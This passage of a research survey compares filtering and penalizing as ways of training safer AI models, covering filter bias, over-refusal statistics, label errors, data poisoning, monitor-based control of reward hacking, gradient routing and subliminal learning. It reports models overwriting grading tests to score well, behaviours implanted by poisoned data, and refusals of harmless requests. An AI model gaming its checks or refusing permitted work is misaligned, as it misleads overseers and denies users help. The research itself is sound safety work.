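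Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labels all the methods shared. People who don't know a dialect may mistake it for abuse, and abusive comments often name the groups they attack, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and the groups' names with toxicity. A cost model trained on these labels would penalize the same harmless text that a filter would delete.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than white mainstream English. In C4, the web collection that Welbl and colleagues used, one popular word list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language.

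That classifier makes many mistakes, however. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts it had selected and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The word list also removed many passages that the speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to imitate. But the dialect appeared in at most 0.18% of the documents in any collection studied, so even a modest loss could matter.

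The direction of the bias depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of named people in web text before and after filtering. A list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter that favoured text resembling a collection of popular web pages removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men. A study of toxicity filters alone can therefore give a misleading picture of which people filtering removes from the data.

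*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences that at least one of four toxicity filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual terms, had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the sample includes only flagged sentences, these figures don't measure how much of all text about each group the list removes.

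Two annotators also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the share in ordinary web text could be lower. These newer studies didn't train models on the filtered text, so the 2021 experiments remain the more direct evidence of lost ability.

### Refusing harmless requests

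*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tests for it with figurative questions, such as how to destroy an inbox before Monday morning, and gives an example of a model refusing a harmless translation. The paper separately counts partial refusals, in which a model answers part of a question and withholds the rest.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 open-weight models. The table shows results for five small models on one of the paper's tests.

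| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata-7B did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so a model's caution barely predicts its safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation either. In its tests, 72 models controlled a simulated health-care robot and refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Most refused fewer than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

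These results don't rule out a trade-off between caution and usefulness. The models differ in training data, size and their developers' skill, and any of these differences could hide a trade-off that each developer faces. To see it, one has to vary the safety training on the same model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) does this with six models that reason before answering. One existing safety training method made them reliably refuse harmful requests, but often made them refuse many more harmless ones. Another reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection. The paper's own method balanced protection and over-refusal better, though it still caused some over-refusal.

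Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others, much as toxicity filters do. In the tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. An earlier Llama model refused to answer a person who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

Caution can make a model less useful in science, where harmless and dangerous work look alike. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set describes the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more worrying organism, and one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. When a language model directs a chain of laboratory software, a single refusal can stop the whole job.

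The researchers scored each model on how well its refusals separate risky prompts from harmless ones, using Youden's index:

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{risky}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}).$$

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and did not detect more of the risky prompts.

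Such refusals may not come from training. Almost every refusal from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues think the refusals come from the service through which users reach the models, not from the models' weights. A company can put a separate safety filter in front of a model, and an outside test would count the filter's mistakes as the model's. Refusal rates measured this way therefore can't be treated as capability lost to a penalty in training.

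### Losses that refusal rates miss

Penalizing unsafe behaviour can make a model less useful even if it still answers every harmless request. Wang and colleagues found that penalizing toxic sentences from Reddit made a model worse at predicting harmless posts from the site. When people in a study by Xu and colleagues compared the steered models' writing with the original model's, more than 80% found one steered model less likely to stay on topic. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when continuing a text in African-American English.

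*RefusalBench* found a milder version in current systems. On the riskiest prompts, nine of 18 leading models often gave partial, hedged answers. Developers may want this when a prompt involves a dangerous pathogen, but researchers with legitimate projects also get less help, and counting refusals doesn't measure this loss.

Penalties can also make a model's output less varied. With the settings used earlier, the formula for the best policy under a penalty makes a response about seven times less likely for each extra unit of cost. Suppose a model has ten equally good and equally likely answers to a harmless question, and the cost model scores five of them one unit higher because they contain alarming words. Those five would fall from 50% of the model's responses to about 12%. Users would still get good answers, but they would mostly see the other five. Detecting this requires sampling many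 answers to the same question before and after safety training and comparing their variety.

### Comparing the two routes fairly

A capability comparison means little if one model is much safer than the other. If one method is better on both safety and capability, the choice is easy, but usually each is better on one. The developer can then train several models with different filter cutoffs and several with different penalty weights, and compare the capability of filtered and penalized models that are equally safe. The token-filtering study compared its two kinds of filter this way, varying how much text they removed.

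The way safety is measured has to fit the threat. A filtered model and a penalized model may comply with the same share of harmful requests today but differ greatly after someone trains them further. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a fair comparison requires models that are equally safe after the same amount of tampering. In robot control, it requires policies that incur the same actual cost when they act. A filter and a penalty with the same threshold $\kappa$ can produce quite different costs, and a policy well below the limit may earn less reward than the limit allows.

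An equal-compute comparison should count all the compute each method needs. For filtering, this includes training the classifier and running it over all the data. For penalizing, it includes the cost model and any extra training runs to find a good penalty weight. Researchers should also state whether the filtered model was trained on fresh text to replace what the filter removed, on more repetitions of the remaining text, or simply on less text. Using fresh text is reasonable for a developer with a web-scale collection, but it would hide filtering's main drawback for someone with a small, fixed log.

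The tests should include subjects close to the removed one as well as distant ones. For a filter aimed at dangerous virology, this means testing the model on vaccine research and ordinary virology, then general biology, then unrelated subjects such as history. A broad average can hide a serious loss in one subject. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, a drop of 20 percentage points in one lowers the average by only 0.35 points.

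Small tests close to the subject give imprecise results. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 3 points if the models' errors are independent. A developer could easily miss a real loss of 2 points and report no significant drop.

The developer should also give both models the same post-training and test them on the same harmless requests. Filtered models, like penalized ones, can learn to refuse too broadly. On knowledge tests, the developer should count refusals and wrong answers separately, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly.

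## What happens when the safety labels are wrong

Suppose that 1% of a corpus of 100 million documents is unsafe. A filter that catches 95% of the unsafe documents and wrongly drops 2% of the rest leaves 50,000 unsafe documents in the corpus and discards 1.98 million good ones. In general, for $N$ documents of which a share $p$ is unsafe,

$$\text{missed} = N\,p\,(1-r), \qquad \text{wrongly dropped} = N\,(1-p)\,f,$$

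where $r$ is the share of unsafe documents that the filter catches and $f$ is the share of safe documents that it drops.

This filter cuts the unsafe share from 1% to about 0.05%, but 68% of the documents it deletes are safe, because there are 99 safe documents for every unsafe one. The ratio is worse for rarer harms. If only 0.1% of the corpus were unsafe, the same filter would delete 21 safe documents for every unsafe one. Real filters have this problem too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

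In the one experiment that compares filtering and penalizing directly, penalizing coped better with unsafe examples that the labels missed, while filtering reduced the model's skill slightly less. Some data can also teach bad behaviour even when every label is correct, and checking its content more carefully may not help.

### When a small residue matters

The effect of 50,000 leftover documents depends on what they have in common. If they are a random mixture of insults, each teaches the model something slightly different, and the model trains on about 2,000 safe documents for each of them. A much smaller number can matter if they all teach the same thing.

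In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents written to implant one specific behaviour. The behaviour was harmless and was chosen because it is easy to measure. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to implant it but 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

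The number of documents a filter misses can matter more than their share of the corpus. A filter with fixed error rates misses 20 times as many documents in a corpus 20 times as large, but the number needed to implant a behaviour stays about the same. Developers of larger models may therefore need more accurate filters to stay equally safe.

However, this result concerns deliberate sabotage, and documents that a filter misses by accident will rarely be as consistent as planted ones. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the implanted behaviour. The result also doesn't necessarily apply to knowledge, since 250 documents can hold only a limited number of facts.

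### Missed examples and false alarms

When an unsafe example is mislabelled as safe, filtering leaves it in the training data, and the policy imitates it with the same weight as any other example. A penalty method fails to penalize it, and if the method also imitates the data, the policy copies it too. The two methods can still have quite different consequences.

In the 100 recordings used earlier, 60 drivers cut in and 40 wait. Of the cut-ins, 40 cost 4 each and 20 cost 28 each, and the limit is 10. If half of the cut-ins that cost 28 are falsely labelled as costing 4, the filter keeps 90 recordings instead of 80, and the cloned policy cuts in 56% of the time instead of 50%. A cost critic trained on the same labels estimates that cutting in costs 8 on average, instead of the true 12. Since 8 is within the limit, the multiplier falls to zero, which removes the penalty on cutting in. The false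 labels therefore make the filtered policy slightly worse but may leave the penalized one with no protection at all. CPQ's sharp decline in DSRL's test with false labels fits this pattern.

When a safe example is wrongly labeled unsafe, filtering removes it, and a developer with plenty of text can replace it. A penalty trains the policy against that example. If a developer penalized everything that the filter above flags, 68% of the penalized documents would be harmless. The model would learn to avoid whatever those documents share with the unsafe ones, such as a dialect or medical vocabulary.

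Penalizing unsafe behaviour also trains the policy against the detector, so the policy can learn unsafe actions that the detector misses, as *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found.

Random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones. If an annotator mislabels one drive in ten at random, unsafe drives are still labelled unsafe more often than safe ones, and more data makes the difference clearer. If the annotator never notices cars cutting in at night, the critic learns to predict that cutting in at night is safe, and more data reinforces the error. A label can also be right about the outcome but wrong about the action, as with the lucky crossings described earlier.

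### Dropping or penalizing flagged attempts

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared the two routes within reinforcement learning, using the same detectors for both. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests used to grade its answers. Exploiting such a flaw to score well without doing the task is called *reward hacking*. The original model almost never did this, but after ordinary training it did so 79% of the time.

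A monitor then labelled each attempt as a hack or not. One version of training excluded the flagged attempts, filtering the model's own output. The other version kept them but subtracted the reward for a correct answer from each flagged attempt's reward.

The training algorithm makes 16 attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. In this experiment, passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, eight wrong ones and four hacks, and the monitor catches three of the hacks. The table shows how far each attempt's reward is from the average.

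| Flagged hacks | Correct answer | Missed hack | Each flagged hack | Sum over the four hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | +1.50 | +1.50 | +1.50 | +6.00 |
| Dropped | +1.85 | +1.85 | 0 | +1.85 |
| Penalized | +2.06 | +2.06 | −0.94 | −0.75 |

When safety labels flag three hacks but miss a fourth, filtering out the flagged hacks leaves the missed one to make hacking more likely, with nothing to counteract it. Penalizing the flagged hacks instead makes hacking less likely overall, because the penalties outweigh the effect of the missed one.

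The experiments broadly agree with this calculation. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the final hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with dropping. Across all the monitors, hacking ended above 20% in four runs with dropping and one with the penalty. A language-model monitor was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85–95% of the hacks. With that monitor, the penalty still protected against hacking, while the model learned to hack in two of the three runs with dropping. In one failed run with another monitor, more than half of the attempts were being dropped, so the few missed hacks had more influence within the remaining data.

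False alarms had the opposite effect. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with the penalty. The reward applies to a whole answer, so a mistaken penalty also discourages the good code in it.

The penalty failed in one run with a monitor that was 90% accurate. A caught hack earned 0.5 points and a missed one earned 3.5, for an average of

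$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

An honest wrong answer earned only 0.5, so hacking was still worthwhile on a problem that the model couldn't solve. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also have increased the penalty for each false alarm. Adding easier problems could also help, because correct answers raise the group's average reward and leave caught hacks further below it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* reports that easier problems can reduce hacking.

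With only three runs per setup, the exact rates are uncertain. In most runs, the model either avoided hacking completely or learned to do it often, and the researchers found no significant relationship between the monitor's accuracy and the final hacking rate. The comparison also favours penalties more than one using a fixed dataset would, because the model keeps producing new hacks for the monitor to catch.

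### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach keeps the mislabelled examples but controls where the network stores what it learns from them. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the basic method. In ordinary training, each example produces a *gradient*, a list of small adjustments to all the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the example's label, so that unwanted knowledge collects in a part of the network that the developer can delete, much like GRAM's modules.

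Shilov and colleagues developed a version for language models called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It sets aside a small removable part in every layer and treats text in three ways:

- **Text labelled as unwanted** adjusts only the removable part.
- **Text that is confidently labelled as wanted** trains the rest of the network with the removable part switched off, so that the model learns to work without it.
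- **All other text** trains the whole network normally.

The third group includes the unwanted text that the classifier missed. Most of what the network learns from this text ends up in the removable part, an effect called *absorption*. Once the removable part has learned to predict Spanish, for example, it also helps to predict an unlabelled Spanish story, so the rest of the network has less to learn from that story. The researchers confirmed that unlabelled unwanted text mostly adjusted the removable weights.

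Researchers measured the benefit by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage rate of 0.7% of the unlabelled text. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage stayed at or below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

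A second experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. The weak filter deleted biology articles, and the strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. A negative number means the method improved on the unfiltered model.

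| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and damaged neighbouring subjects much less than the strict filter did. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they trained on more general text in the time that filtering saved.

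The knowledge was also about as hard to restore after SGTM as after filtering. Recovery took 92 million tokens of biology with either SGTM or the strict filter, 85 million with the weak filter, and 13 million with a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

Localization is attractive when a classifier misses a lot of dangerous text, but it protects less against false alarms. If a history article is mislabelled as biology, it trains only the removable part of the model, and when the developer deletes that part, the model loses most of what it learned from the article. The experiments used very small models and measured only how well they predict text. Shilov and colleagues expect that their models, like filtered ones, could still use dangerous information from a prompt. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, by Hu, Ward and colleagues, applies gradient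 routing to reward hacking.

### Bad reasoning behind correct answers

Localization still needs someone to recognize at least some of the bad examples. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) showed that a model can learn to cheat from a dataset that contains no examples of cheating.

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution fails the wrong test, while a hack adds a special case to pass it. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

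1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and deleted any remaining hacks. A language model did most of the checking. The researchers also inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that it had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
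3. They trained the original model on those solutions without the instruction to pass the tests.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, the same solutions made the model hack less, so the difference came from removing the instruction.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each solution probably explains this. It mentioned the test cases in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considers working around the incorrect tests but then writes the correct function. A filter that judges only the final code keeps this example, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning as well as the code. Without the original instruction, it learns to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to,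 and it doesn't always then choose the honest solution.

Training other models on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In every case, the model still hacked more than one trained with the instruction left in. For a model that often hacks, the honest endings may matter more than the suspicious reasoning.

Some readers of the study objected that the training and test conditions weren't identical, because the researchers removed hacks from one and not the other. Others asked for a version trained on the code alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. The study doesn't include that test, and it covers only this task and a multiple-choice variant. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

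A stricter filter could remove suspicious reasoning as well as hacks. But seven of ten randomly chosen passages looked innocent, so it isn't clear how much this would help.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data may contain nothing suspicious to find. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on what remains. The student often comes to prefer owls too.

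*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and a seven-billion-parameter model. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal 3.1% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference did so 2.9% of the time, and a student of the cat-loving teacher did so 91.1% of the time.

A content filter fails here because it judges one example at a time. Suppose the hidden instruction raises the share of lists that begin with a 7 from 10% to 11%. In a dataset of 25,800 lists, about 2,840 would begin with a 7 instead of 2,580. That difference is more than five times the variation expected from chance, but an unbiased model could have written any one of the lists. Because the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, the internal change that best reproduces many such small shifts may also reproduce the preference. Researchers still disagree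 about the exact mechanism.

The effect depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats. The student chose the cat 3% of the time when training could change all the weights, and 87% of the time when it could change only a very small add-on to the network. Other restrictions that keep a model close to its starting point also strengthened the effect. This is a concern for penalizing methods, which often use such a restriction to keep training stable. Larger datasets strengthened the effect too, and with enough data it appeared even when all the weights could change.

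*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning as fragile. In one experiment, a student chose the wolf up to 50% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but only about 13% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect is also much weaker when the teacher and student start from different models. This fragility limits the danger, but it also means that a developer could miss the trait by testing a student under the wrong conditions.

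Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found something similar with harmful behaviour rather than a harmless fondness for cats. A language model wrote about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools. Some of the records included harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's program. Dixit then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on different versions of the records and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test scenario.

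| Training records | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| With harmful actions | 24.9% |
| Same records, harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Written without harmful actions from the start | 15.5% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Something in the remaining steps seems to have caused the effect, perhaps the choice of tools or their order, but the experiment doesn't show what. Training on records that had been harmless from the start also produced more than half of the increase, so much of it came from training on this kind of record, harmful or not. The leaking test used a single prompt, and none of the models showed scheming in a separate set of tests.

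The source of data like this can be more informative than its content. The control student in the cat experiment trained on the same kind of numbers as the biased student, and only the teacher's instruction differed. A developer who records which model wrote each example, and under what instructions, can discard everything from a suspect source. The developer can also penalize bad behaviour in the student, but only if they know which behaviour to test for.
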